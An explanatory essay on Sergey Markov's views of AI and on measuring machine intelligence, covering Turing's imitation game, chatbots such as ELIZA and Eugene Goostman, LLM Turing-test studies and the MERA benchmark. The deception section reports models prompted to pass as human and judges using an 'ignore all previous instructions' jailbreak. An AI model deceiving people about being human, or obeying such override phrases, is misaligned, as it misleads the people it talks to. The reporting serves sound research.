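# Sergey Markov on the Turing test, chatbots and measuring machine intelligence

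## Who Sergey Markov is and what Markov means by artificial intelligence

Sergey Markov (also spelled Sergei Markoff) is a Russian developer of artificial intelligence and a popular historian of the field. He wrote the chess program SmarThink, founded the popular-science portal "XX2 ВЕК" ("22nd Century") and directs the development of AI technology at the Russian bank and technology group Sberbank (also known as Sber). His book "Охота на электроовец" ("The Hunt for Electric Sheep"), whose title refers to Philip K. Dick's novel "Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?", is a long Russian-language history of AI. Markov builds systems that other people want to evaluate, and he has also helped write tests of machine intelligence, including MERA, a set of Russian-language tasks for language models.

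Markov first worked on chess, and his program SmarThink won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the championship of the Commonwealth of Independent States a year later. Such programs search the possible moves to a limited depth and score the positions they reach, which exposes them to the horizon problem. A program about to lose a piece may find a few pointless checks that delay the loss until just past the depth where the search stops, and so score the position as if the piece were safe. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Markov introduced a remedy in 2003 that is now named after him and Mikhail Botvinnik, the world champion who later worked on chess programs. The program works out what its opponent would do if the program passed its turn. If the same threat reappears later in the line, the moves in between have only delayed it, so the program searches that line more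 deeply.

At Sberbank, Markov first led a group working on machine learning, especially speech technology. By 2021 he was head of experimental machine learning at SberDevices, which RUSSOFT, the Russian software association, describes as a branch of the "state-controlled" Sber. SberDevices had developed ruGPT-3, a Russian counterpart to OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. ruGPT-3 was used to produce a book of stories by the writer Pepperstein and a "Neuro Pepperstein". Pepperstein liked the generated stories but saw no resemblance to his own.

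Much the same team then made ruDALL-E, which generates images from written descriptions. Markov described the project to the software company Serokell in *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*. The larger version had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the team collected 120 million image-text pairs for the project. Sber's main product of this kind today is GigaChat, a conversational service.

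Markov gave a long account of his views in *Эпоха разумных систем* ("The Age of Intelligent Systems"), an interview in the December 2025 issue of the Belarusian journal Наука и инновации. He speaks as an interested party. His employer, Sber, is in the chatbot business, and when the interviewer asked which of its projects was entirely unique, he named GigaChat. His opinions on how useful AI is and how lightly governments should regulate it also suit a company that sells it. That is no reason to dismiss them, but his claims about the history of the field deserve more trust than his claims about Sber's products, because outsiders can check the history more easily.

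### Language models, chatbots, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to do this from very large amounts of text. Developers usually then train it further to follow instructions, so that it answers a question rather than adding similar questions. Most LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

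A chatbot is any program that converses in ordinary language. The word covers programs that follow hand-written rules and programs that use a language model, so two chatbots may have almost nothing in common except how people use them.

An LLM agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. Markov contrasts agents with ordinary generative systems, which take a request and produce the result, such as a picture, in one go. Developers train an agent's model to place special commands in the text it writes. The surrounding software carries out each command, such as a web search or a calculation, and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The model then writes its next step. Agents usually have some form of long-term memory too. Markov compares an agent to a person multiplying five-digit numbers, who could try to do it mentally but would normally use pen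 and paper or a calculator.

He adds that the first systems of several cooperating agents date from the 1970s and that language models gave the idea a "second wind". GigaChat 4, which Sberbank presented in November 2026, is a current example. Sberbank's representatives told CNews (*Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4*, 2026) that the model draws up a plan, acts on it, checks the result and corrects its mistakes, and that it can work in the background for several hours without disturbing the user.

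The last basic term is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different systems can be compared. If people take the test as well, their score is the human baseline. The ruDALL-E team's work shows why developers want benchmarks. To follow the model's progress during training, the team gave it test prompts of varying difficulty, and the most revealing were those for cats. Asked for "a cat with a red ribbon", early versions drew one cat with three ears, another with an odd shape and a third slightly out of focus. Later cats were much better, but it is hard to tell by eye how much better, or whether a rival model draws better ones. Markov told Serokell that his team was already working on new benchmarks for models like ruDALL-E, and that it routinely included ethical tests.

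### What counts as artificial intelligence

For years, Markov has treated the definition of AI as a problem. Markov (2018) began a lecture on AI in medicine by spending a few minutes on what the term means. In the 2025 interview, he describes AI technologies as tools meant to multiply people's intellectual abilities and widen the limits of what the human mind can do, but he gives no formal definition.

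As a working definition, this is too broad. A pocket calculator plainly extends an intellectual ability, and Markov himself uses it as an example of a tool outside the brain. But the same example includes pen and paper, which nobody calls AI. To exclude them, we have to require that the machine carry out part of the intellectual work itself, a condition Markov does not state in the interview. A calculator multiplies numbers while paper only stores them, so the amended definition still includes the calculator as a very simple case of AI.

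Arithmetic was once a paid job done by people called "computers", which may make it seem less absurd to count a calculator as artificial intelligence. People tend to stop saying a task takes intelligence once a machine does it reliably, and researchers call this the AI effect. Markov mentioned it to Serokell when he predicted that models combining text and images would change the public's idea of AI and push the bar "even higher". A definition that includes the calculator at least stays the same, whereas one based on what impresses people will give different answers in different decades if the bar rises whenever a machine clears it.

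A chess program such as SmarThink is an easier case, because it chooses its own moves, a task that takes judgement in a human player. It also extends the abilities of anyone who uses it to analyse a game. But chess is all it does, and improving its play would bring it no closer to doing other tasks, such as reading a letter aloud.

A conversational model also counts as AI under the purpose Markov gives, as do the calculator and the chess program. The important difference between them is breadth. The calculator and the chess program each handle one task or one narrow family of tasks, while the conversational model is general, or at least much more general. The same model can summarise a contract, translate a poem or correct code, although nobody built it for any one of these jobs.

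Writers often call one-task systems "weak" AI and a machine that could match people at all kinds of tasks "strong" AI, but others use "strong" to mean a machine with a real mind. The Russian computer scientist Igor Kalyaev points out in *How to Measure Artificial Intelligence?* that neither term has a generally accepted definition.

A system can also become general by combining specialized models. Markov says that GigaChat contains many different models, and that a separate one, Kandinsky Image, draws the picture when a user wants one. ruDALL-E itself combined three networks. The first generated several rough images from the description, using different settings, the second picked the one that best fitted the words, and the third enlarged it. To the user, this looks like a single system. Anyone evaluating it has to decide whether to test the whole system or its parts, because good selection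 can hide mediocre image generation.

### The story of AI winters

The public's idea of how the field is doing shifts with fashion, as does its idea of intelligence. Histories of AI often divide its past into springs and winters, with funding growing when hopes are high and shrinking after disappointment. The 1970s are the standard example of a winter. Markov says he regards this popular scheme "with a certain irony", because the supposedly failed periods were often full of research.

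Markov lists several advances from the 1970s. Researchers built the first convolutional neural networks, which detect the same small visual pattern wherever it appears in an image and which later led to the deep learning revolution. Optical character recognition, the reading of printed or written text by machine, improved considerably. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built on its earlier pattern-recognition programme MINOS, which he considers largely the ancestor of modern text-reading systems. SRI also achieved results advanced for their time in speech recognition, dialogue understanding and robot control.

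Markov's list holds up fairly well, though he stretches the dates a little. MINOS belongs mostly to the 1960s, and the best-known early convolutional network, Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, appeared only at the very end of the 1970s. The list also doesn't fully answer the claim Markov opposes. People who speak of a winter usually mean that funding and confidence collapsed, and the researchers who remained could still have done good work. Markov partly concedes this, since he accepts the word "winter" only in the sense that society had turned its attention elsewhere. His examples do show that a field's reputation is a poor guide to what its researchers are achieving. In the 1970s, few people outside the field would have picked out a neural network for reading characters as especially worth watching.

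Markov told Наука и инновации that a market correction is possible, and in some areas probably inevitable, but he does not expect progress to stop, because AI is already part of everyday products. Search engines, phone cameras and voice interfaces all depend on machine learning, whether or not their users think of it as AI. This is a sound argument that AI will stay in use, but a weaker one against a slowdown in research, since a widely used technology can still improve slowly.

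### AI as a set of techniques

An interviewer asked Markov whether a single law for artificial intelligence made sense, given that AI is a tool comparable to "matrix multiplication". Matrix multiplication combines two tables of numbers into a third, and neural networks spend most of their computing time on it. Markov suggested swapping the terms to hear how silly a "law for regulating matrix multiplication" sounds. His point was that AI techniques are versatile and varied, and that each field that uses them has its own conditions.

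He admitted that the swap was "not too exact". He did not say why, but the comparison has at least three weaknesses. Matrix multiplication is also used in computer graphics and engineering, where nobody speaks of AI. Some AI hardly needs it, since a classical chess program gets most of its strength from searching through moves. Most importantly, a multiplication has no consequences until somebody uses it, whereas a system that refuses a loan has already affected someone. Markov takes that last point seriously. In the same interview, he worried about people who cannot challenge an algorithm's decision and noted with approval that automated vehicles go through strict certification. His comparison is an argument for separate rules in separate fields, not for having no rules.

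Markov also doesn't tie AI to the currently dominant technique. The computation a standard transformer needs grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation to process. Markov names several rival designs intended to avoid this. He says none has yet shown a radical advantage over the transformer across a wide range of tasks, though some work noticeably better in particular cases. He is wary of predicting that developers will have replaced the transformer with one of them in five years, but he thinks it could well happen.

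Markov draws no conclusion about measurement from this, but it follows fairly directly that if "artificial intelligence" covers many techniques serving many purposes, no single test can grade all of it. We judge a chess program by its games and a text-recognition program by the characters it gets wrong, so putting both on one scale would tell us little about either.

Even one technique used for one task can need more than one score, because a respectable average can hide the people for whom the technique often fails. Markov cites Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who found that face recognition systems were accurate for light-skinned faces but considerably less accurate for dark-skinned ones, and less accurate for women than for men. Markov blames unbalanced training data.

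The variety of tasks in AI is a strong argument against using one test for the whole field, but a weaker one against using one test for a general model. When one model plays chess, reads documents and holds a conversation, it seems fair to ask how capable it is overall, and Kalyaev proposes a quantitative measure of the "power" of AI for comparing different systems. Such a measure can be useful, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give chess relative to conversation, and a different weighting may rank a different system first. The argument is weakest if one activity draws on so many abilities at once that success in it could stand in for success in the rest. Conversation is the oldest candidate for such an activity.

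## The imitation game and the chatbots built to win it

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the classic case for testing machines through conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He started from the question "Can machines think?" but soon dropped it. If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", he wrote, we would have to settle it with an opinion poll. He thought that was absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

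### Turing's game

The imitation game has three players: a man, a woman and an interrogator, or judge, who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The judge asks them questions and must work out which is the man. The answers are typewritten so that the players' voices don't identify them. The man tries to mislead the judge. If asked about his hair, for example, he might claim that it is shingled, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can add that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because the man can type the same thing.

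A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asks whether the judge will decide wrongly as often as when a man plays it. Taken literally, this means the machine has to pass for a woman, as the man did. Later in the paper, however, Turing gives the woman's part to a man. In the Turing test as people now usually run it, the judge tries to tell a machine from a human, whatever the human's sex.

The swap avoids an argument about words. When Наука и инновации asked Markov whether LLM agents think, reflect and plan, he answered "in a certain sense" and mentioned their ability to build chains of reasoning. Two people could accept this reasonable answer and still disagree about whether the agents think, but they could hardly disagree about how often a judge guessed wrong.

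Typing also hides the machine's body, but the judge can still ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet (the player declines), a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Being slow and occasionally wrong can help a machine in this game, and Turing assumes that its best strategy is to answer as a person naturally would.

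Turing saw that the game could be unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. Likewise, a machine might think in its own way and still fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection "very strong" but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine does manage to play well. Success in the game therefore counts in a machine's favour, but failure proves little.

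Turing also made a forecast in the paper that people often mistake for the pass mark. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this is a prediction about machines around the year 2000, separate from the criterion itself.

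The criterion has no fixed percentage, because it compares the machine with a man playing the same part. A machine that fools the judge in 30% of games has met the forecast, but it plays worse than the men if they fool the judge in 40% of games and better if they do so in only 20%. The game therefore has to be run with people too.

Turing was asking whether any imaginable computer would do well in the imitation game, not proposing an experiment with the computers of his day. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) describes the game as a philosophical thought experiment that later researchers turned into a benchmark. The chatbots below all come from that later use.

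### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, the first famous chatbot, in 1966. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. When a user types "I am worried about my exam," ELIZA searches the sentence for keywords on its list and finds "I am". A rule attached to that keyword puts the rest of the sentence after "How long have you been". The program also swaps the pronouns, so "my" becomes "your", and it replies "How long have you been worried about your exam?" If it finds no keyword, it replies with a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Nothing in the program represents what an exam is, and it applies the same rule even when the resulting question makes no sense.

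The therapist role hides much of this, since a therapist can keep answering questions with questions without seeming ignorant. People credited ELIZA with human qualities anyway, and researchers still call the tendency to see such qualities in simple programs the ELIZA effect.

Lecture slides from the University of Miami show ELIZA next to STUDENT, a program Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1964 to solve algebra problems stated in English. Given that the number of Tom's customers is twice the square of 20% of the number of his advertisements, and that he runs 45 advertisements, STUDENT extracts the equations and answers 162. ELIZA could not solve such a problem. But nobody would have mistaken STUDENT for a person, and ELIZA would surely have beaten it in an imitation game.

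Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, turned the game into a regular contest in 1991. Judges for the Loebner Prize held typed conversations with programs and people, and ranked them by how human they seemed. The best program won a bronze medal and some money every year, even if the judges could easily tell it was a program. Loebner reserved larger prizes for a program that judges could not tell from a person, and nobody won them. To win the annual medal, a programmer only had to beat the other entrants, and it was much easier to do that with a good stock of jokes and evasions than by teaching a machine about the world.

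### Eugene Goostman and Sonia

News reports in June 2014 called the chatbot Eugene Goostman the first program to pass the Turing test. Its main creators were Russian-born Vladimir Veselov and Ukrainian-born Eugene Demchenko, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Bot First Ever to Pass Turing Test* (2014). They gave it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. He loves Eminem, hates Britney Spears and has a guinea pig that squeals along to the "Ode to Joy", according to New East Digital Archive's *Man vs machine* (2014).

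The character makes the program's weaknesses seem natural. A judge expects a boy of 13 to have gaps in his knowledge, and expects a Ukrainian boy to write odd English. He can also change the subject without seeming broken. A University of Utah lecture reproduces part of a conversation with the journalist Lance Ulanoff, who asked Goostman what he thought of computers. Goostman asked in reply whether Ulanoff liked computer games. He also made a joke that a programmer could have written in advance. When Ulanoff asked what he wanted to be when he grew up, he said perhaps a gynaecologist, like his father, so that he would finally understand where children come from.

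At the Royal Society in London, Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Truthdig's *Computer Passes Landmark Artificial Intelligence Test* called this "3 percent more than the test requires", which treats Turing's forecast as a requirement.

Even as a test of the forecast, the result is weak. Thirty-three percent fits 10 judges out of 30. On that count we can work out a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate behind a small sample:

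(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (1/3), n is the number of judges (30) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 19% to 51%, so the result does not show that Goostman's true rate was above 30%. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 30% would fool ten or more of the 30 judges about 41% of the time.

Critics objected within days, and Veselov answered them in New East Digital Archive. One of the makers also conceded to The Moscow Times that Goostman had yet to prove his sentience. Turing's game doesn't test for sentience, so this concession weakens the claim less than the small panel and the convenient character do.

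A Russian chatbot contest run by the company Nanosemantics had a similar weakness. Each chatbot held 15 three-minute conversations with the judges, who then decided whether they had been talking to a machine or a human. ITMO News interviewed the maker of "Sonia", a chatbot entered in the contest that posed as an eighth-grade girl who lives with her granny, likes dancing and is bad at maths. The maker made up Sonia's favourite school subjects and the names of her parents and friends, because judges were likely to ask about them.

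The format suited this kind of preparation. In a later experiment with five-minute games, the median conversation had 8 messages in 4.2 minutes. At that pace, a three-minute talk contains about six messages, half of them from the chatbot. The Nanosemantics judges may have gone faster, since they had only one conversation to follow, but they still had little time to get past a prepared family history. Being bad at maths also gave Sonia an excuse for failing one of Turing's sample questions. With 15 talks per chatbot, one changed verdict would move the score by almost seven percentage points.

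### Language models in the three-player game

Judges in such contests often talk to one partner at a time and say whether it is human. *Who are you?* reports that in one such experiment with GPT-4, judges took the best version of the model for a human in 49.7% of games. That falls short of a pass, because they recognised real people as human more often, though still only 66% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to the three-player format. The judge has a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and has to pick the human. The judge can therefore compare the two directly, and since exactly one of them is a machine, a random guess is right half the time.

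They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The language models got one of two prompts. The minimal prompt contained an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human, along with some recent news and facts about the study. The persona prompt added an instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention.

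In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute trial. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
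| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

These results are much stronger evidence that a machine passed than Goostman's 33%. The five-minute studies alone had 1,023 games, and judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human significantly more often than chance. Turing's own criterion would have required running the man-woman game for comparison, but a 50% threshold is at least as strict unless men in that game fool the judge more than half the time.

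The table also shows that Turing's forecast would make a poor pass mark. Judges were right in 64% of games against GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt, which is below Turing's 70%, but they could still tell it from a person more often than not. Among the Prolific participants, ELIZA, which uses rules from the 1960s, came within three points of the 70% mark.

GPT-4o's low score should be interpreted with care because the model never got the persona prompt. When it had a persona in an earlier two-player study, judges took it for human 77% of the time. Much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from a few paragraphs of instructions about how to behave.

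Goostman, Sonia and the successful language models all played young people. Jones and Bergen answer the suspicion of cheap tricks by pointing to the three-player design. To reach 50%, a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with, so they conclude that tricks alone are not enough. That argument works against evasions like Goostman's, since a real person on the other half of the screen will usually answer the question. It works less well against the persona, because the researchers tried five prompts on seven models before choosing the best combinations, while the human witnesses got no coaching. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have done as well as the model if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

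Two other trials from 2026 show how far the result generalizes. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a language model in Finnish, where the researchers expected imitation to be harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. The model met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, but the sample is about as small as Goostman's. Leaving out the undecided games, the Wilson interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35% to 67%, so their true accuracy could be no better than chance or as high as two in three.

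Speech changes the outcome. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real conversations between people to be human up to 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Every speech system scored well below 50%, and the worst scored 7%. Synthetic voices did worse than real people even when they read scripts very close to real conversations. Turing excluded the voice because he wanted to test the intellect, and this trial suggests that his rule still helps machines a lot.

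### Deception and the expert judge

The main objection to the test is that it rewards a machine for deceiving and resembling people, whether or not it is intelligent. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. His co-author Bergen says that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a model is, and that the models won partly because they made the kinds of mistakes a person would.

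The judges' behavior supports Bergen. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mostly cited the style of the writing and the flow of the conversation. Some took ELIZA for a human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Among the most accurate reasons for judging a witness human was that it lacked knowledge any AI should have, so a machine can score low because it knows too much. It can also score low because it is honest. Jones and Bergen note that a language model with no prompt would fail because it would admit to being an AI.

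Goncalves (2025) defends the test against six common criticisms, including the charge that it encourages fooling people. He considers them unfair to Turing's argument and to the history of AI, and argues that Weizenbaum co-opted the original test. He has a point about Turing, who wanted to show that a machine could in principle do well at a demanding game. But using the game to rank real systems still creates an incentive to fool people. Markov describes the purpose of AI as extending people's intellectual abilities, which Goostman does not seem to have done.

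One reply is that the published trials were too easy. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a machine that fools many people some of the time might not fool a trained judge. An expert with unlimited time could return to an early answer hours later or check whether the witness can learn an unfamiliar game, and would also know which tricks work. Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few of them thought of it.

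The evidence for this reply is mixed so far. LLaMa with the persona and ELIZA both fooled Prolific judges somewhat less often in 15 minutes than in five, but even then the judges did no better than chance against either language model. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference. But the students did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. In the speech trial, people's experience mattered more than their demographics. Jones and Bergen recruited no experts, offered no rewards for accuracy, gave judges no feedback and ran no game longer than 15 minutes.

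*Beyond pass or fail* helps explain what an expert judge could add. A judge may fail to spot a machine because its answers contain nothing to distinguish them from a person's, or because the judge misses the differences. The study also used language models as judges, and GPT-5 identified the distinguishing information more accurately than GPT-4. If a better judge can find more in the same kind of text, ordinary people's failure to spot a machine does not show that its answers were indistinguishable from a person's.

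The expert test is probably much harder, and passing it would show far more than getting through five minutes of small talk. A machine would need a good memory, a consistent story and probably a fair amount of general ability. But the objection about deception still applies, because the machine would have to hide whatever it does better than people, and an expert would be better at noticing when it failed to. A machine could fail because it lacked ability or because it solved a problem too quickly. A tester who wants to give credit for the quick solution has to stop requiring the machine to seem human and score its answers instead, as the Winograd tasks and MERA's ruTiE do.

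## Testing language models by tasks

Markov has helped build a benchmark that works this way. *MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of Russian-language tasks on which a model gets credit for right answers, whether or not they sound human. Markov is one of the paper's 20 authors.

### How MERA works

The original benchmark has 21 tasks covering ten skills, among them common sense, logic, world knowledge and computer code. Eleven are problems people can solve without special training, and six resemble exams and need expertise. The other four test ethics, for example by checking whether a model recognises hate speech. They don't count towards the total score because people disagree about the right criteria.

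Each item combines an instruction with the data for one question. Models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, so the team wrote several instructions for each task. Each question is always paired with the same instruction, so every model receives the same text. In some tasks, a few solved examples come first.

The scoring program has two ways of getting an answer. If a task allows only a few answers, the program calculates how likely the model is to continue the text with each of them and picks the likeliest. It does this by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer:

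LL(answer) = Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.3, the program counts "1" as its answer, even if the model would have written a chatty paragraph when generating text freely. The team used this method to measure skill rather than how well a model follows rules about commas and spaces. For open questions, the model writes its answer and the program compares it with the answer key. The total score is the average of the task scores.

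The first results, now out of date, covered 19 models. The best, Mistral, scored 40.0 out of 100, while people scored 88.7 and random answers 20.5. Sber's own ruGPT-3.5 scored 20.8, barely above chance. The team left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not supply the probabilities that the scoring program needed.

### Two descendants of the Turing test

In the MERA task ruTiE (from "Turing-test Interview Emulation"), the model answers 430 questions in a single dialogue, choosing between two answers each time. The questions cover subjects such as facts, humour, irony and swearing. In the paper's example, the dialogue has just established that a human has two legs. The next question is "And what about an ant?", and the model must choose "Six" over "Also two". The question makes no sense without the one before it, so a correct answer requires the context of the conversation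 as well as a fact about ants. The dialogue also includes the model's own earlier choices, so one mistake can lead to others.

ruTiE drops the judge and the human rival of Turing's game, and with them the reason to deceive. A model loses nothing by answering too fast or knowing too much. But it never has to produce a reply either. Recognising the better of two jokes is easier than making one, and nobody follows up on a suspicious answer.

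RWSD uses Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. His best-known example is about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". "They" means the councillors, but if we replace "feared" with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about councils and protests. Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed such sentences in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. A chatbot can't avoid answering them by changing the subject, as Goostman did when it asked the judge about computer games.

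Fenogenova and colleagues give an RWSD example with the text "A trinket from Pompeii that has survived the centuries". The model must determine whether "that" refers to the trinket, which it does. This item is weaker than Winograd's, particularly in Russian, where such pronouns agree with their nouns in gender and number, so grammar alone may be enough to find the answer.

The ruTiE and RWSD tasks both offer two choices, so guessing would score about 50%. None of the first 19 models scored above 53% on either task, while people scored 94.2% on ruTiE and 83.8% on RWSD.

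### Reading a score sheet

MERA's *GigaChat-Pro* (2024), a score sheet from that July, gives Sber's model 0.537 overall. The table compares some of the model's task scores with those in MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) and *Human Benchmark* (2023). The last column comes from the original paper.

| Task | GigaChat-Pro, July 2024 | GigaChat-3.1-Ultra, March 2026 | People | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
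| Simple addition (SimpleAr) | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| School science (ruWorldTree) | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.935 | 0.230 |
| Turing-test interview (ruTiE) | 0.791 | 0.893 | 0.942 | 0.472 |
| Winograd schemas (RWSD) | 0.585 | 0.662 | 0.835 | 0.519 |
| State school exam in Russian (USE) | 0.338 | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.064 |
| Balanced brackets (BPS) | 0.318 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Arithmetic in several steps (ruMultiAr) | 0.273 | 0.485 | 0.998 | 0.000 |
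| Longest shared sequence of letters (LCS) | 0.090 | 0.170 | 0.560 | 0.096 |
| Overall | 0.537 | 0.712 | 0.852 | 0.205 |

GigaChat-Pro scored 0.537 overall, but its results varied widely between tasks. It matched people on school science, did no better than chance at comparing strings of letters, and did worse than chance at telling whether brackets balance.

The two-choice scores also overstate GigaChat-Pro's ability, because guessing gets about half the answers right. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1. For GigaChat-Pro, k is about 58% on ruTiE but only 17% on RWSD. Pure guessing would do this well on RWSD's 260 questions less than 1% of the time, so the model probably had some real ability, but not much.

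The school exam was harder to answer by guessing. It is the Unified State Exam that Russian pupils take on leaving school, with the essay left out. A score of 0.338 corresponds to about 11.5 of the 34 available points, while people average almost 24. By 2020, a combination of specialised systems from a Russian AI competition had scored 69% on the exam with the essay included, slightly above the human average. GigaChat-Pro was far more general but did much worse on this exam.

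For most tasks, the human score in the table may also overstate how well one person would do, because it is the score of a majority vote among at least five people on each question. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority answer will be right about 94% of the time. The human score on ruTiE is also 94%, so GigaChat-Pro's 0.791 may have been closer to a single person's score than the table suggests. Real mistakes tend to cluster on the hard questions, so a typical person probably scores between 80% and 94%. The school exam doesn't have this problem, because its human score is an average from real exams.

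GigaChat's score rose from 0.537 to 0.712, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first averages 17 tasks and the second 15. On the 13 tasks that count towards both, the average rose from 0.535 to 0.705, while people score 0.845. Even this comparison is approximate, because the paper and the later score sheet give different human scores on LCS, which suggests the organisers may have changed some of the questions. Progress was clearly uneven, as the exam score doubled while RWSD rose by less than eight points.

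GigaChat's 2026 score on multi-step arithmetic looks strange for such a large model. The system prompt probably explains much of this, because it told the model to give only the number, with no working.

The task is meant to test whether a model can break a calculation into steps, so forbidding the steps partly defeats the purpose. Markov's comparison with a person multiplying five-digit numbers applies here, because GigaChat had to do the calculation without writing out the steps.

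Other models have outscored people on the tasks derived from Turing's game. MERA's *GPT-5.4* (2026) ranks OpenAI's model sixth, with 0.821 overall and higher scores than people on ruTiE, RWSD, the school exam and LCS. MERA's *GLM-5.1* (2026) reports 0.804 overall for that model, which also outscored people on the first three of these tasks. The results sheet for people ranks them second overall, so at least one entry has beaten their average. GigaChat-3.1-Ultra ranks 22nd.

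A model can rank high overall and still fail unexpectedly on one task. MERA's *GPT-5.2* (2025) placed the model 15th overall and fourth on RWSD, a Winograd schema task, but 274th on PARus, where the model picks the likelier cause or consequence of an event. People get 98% on PARus. Since GPT-5.2 did so well on Winograd schemas, it probably failed PARus because of the answer format rather than a lack of common sense. Rankings also go out of date quickly. MERA's *GigaChat 2 Pro* (2025) placed the model ninth with a score of 0.649, and MERA later listed the same entry 38th with the same score.

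### Exams written for people

Sber also enters GigaChat for university exams. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) describes a two-part exam. In the first part, the model correctly answered 76.9% of 500 new multiple-choice questions written by the Moscow institute's professors. That figure may be an average over the nine subject areas, since no whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives exactly 76.9%.

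A commission of eight senior academics then examined GigaChat. They picked three of 45 exam tickets, each with a theoretical question and an applied task, and asked the model to clarify and explain its answers. It scored 7 out of 10, which is a grade of 4, or "good".

In the oral part, an examiner can press a vague answer, which ruTiE doesn't allow. A judge in the imitation game can do the same, but the examiner gives marks for being right. However, the sample is tiny, since three tickets contain only six tasks, and the marks depend more on the commission's judgement than they would with an answer key.

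An exam grade means less for a model than for a student. Examiners can test a student on a few topics because people who can explain those topics usually have a range of related abilities. Models don't follow this pattern. GigaChat-3.1-Ultra scores nearly as well as the average pupil on the state exam but gets less than half of the multi-step sums right under MERA's conditions. A "good" from Skoltech is decent evidence that GigaChat can answer computer science questions, but weak evidence that it could do a graduate's job.

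### Leaks, interested graders and saturation

The simplest way for a benchmark to fail is for the model to have seen the answers during training. MERA's organisers keep the answers to the scored tasks secret and forbid developers to train on the benchmark's data. But in the original system developers ran the questions on their own machines and uploaded the results, so a dishonest developer could get people to answer the questions and then train a model on their answers. Fenogenova and colleagues accept that indirect leaks remain possible.

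Multiple choice causes a different problem, because it can make partial knowledge look complete. GigaChat-Pro scored 0.816 on ruMMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question. On CheGeKa, a quiz with open answers, none of its answers exactly matched the key, while people matched it on 64.5% of questions. The quiz is harder, so the format can't explain the whole gap, but a model answering open questions can't pick the answer from a list.

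MERA's *Find a benchmark* describes the project as independent, but 16 of the original paper's 20 authors, including Markov, listed their affiliation as SaluteDevices, the Sber company behind GigaChat. The organisers say they publish the code, fix the settings, score automatically and check the logs before publishing a result. The rankings support them to some extent, since a leaderboard rigged for Sber would be unlikely to place its flagship model 22nd. But these safeguards don't settle who chooses the tasks, and that choice affects the ranking. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) gives the same model only 0.361 on a separate set of programming tasks.

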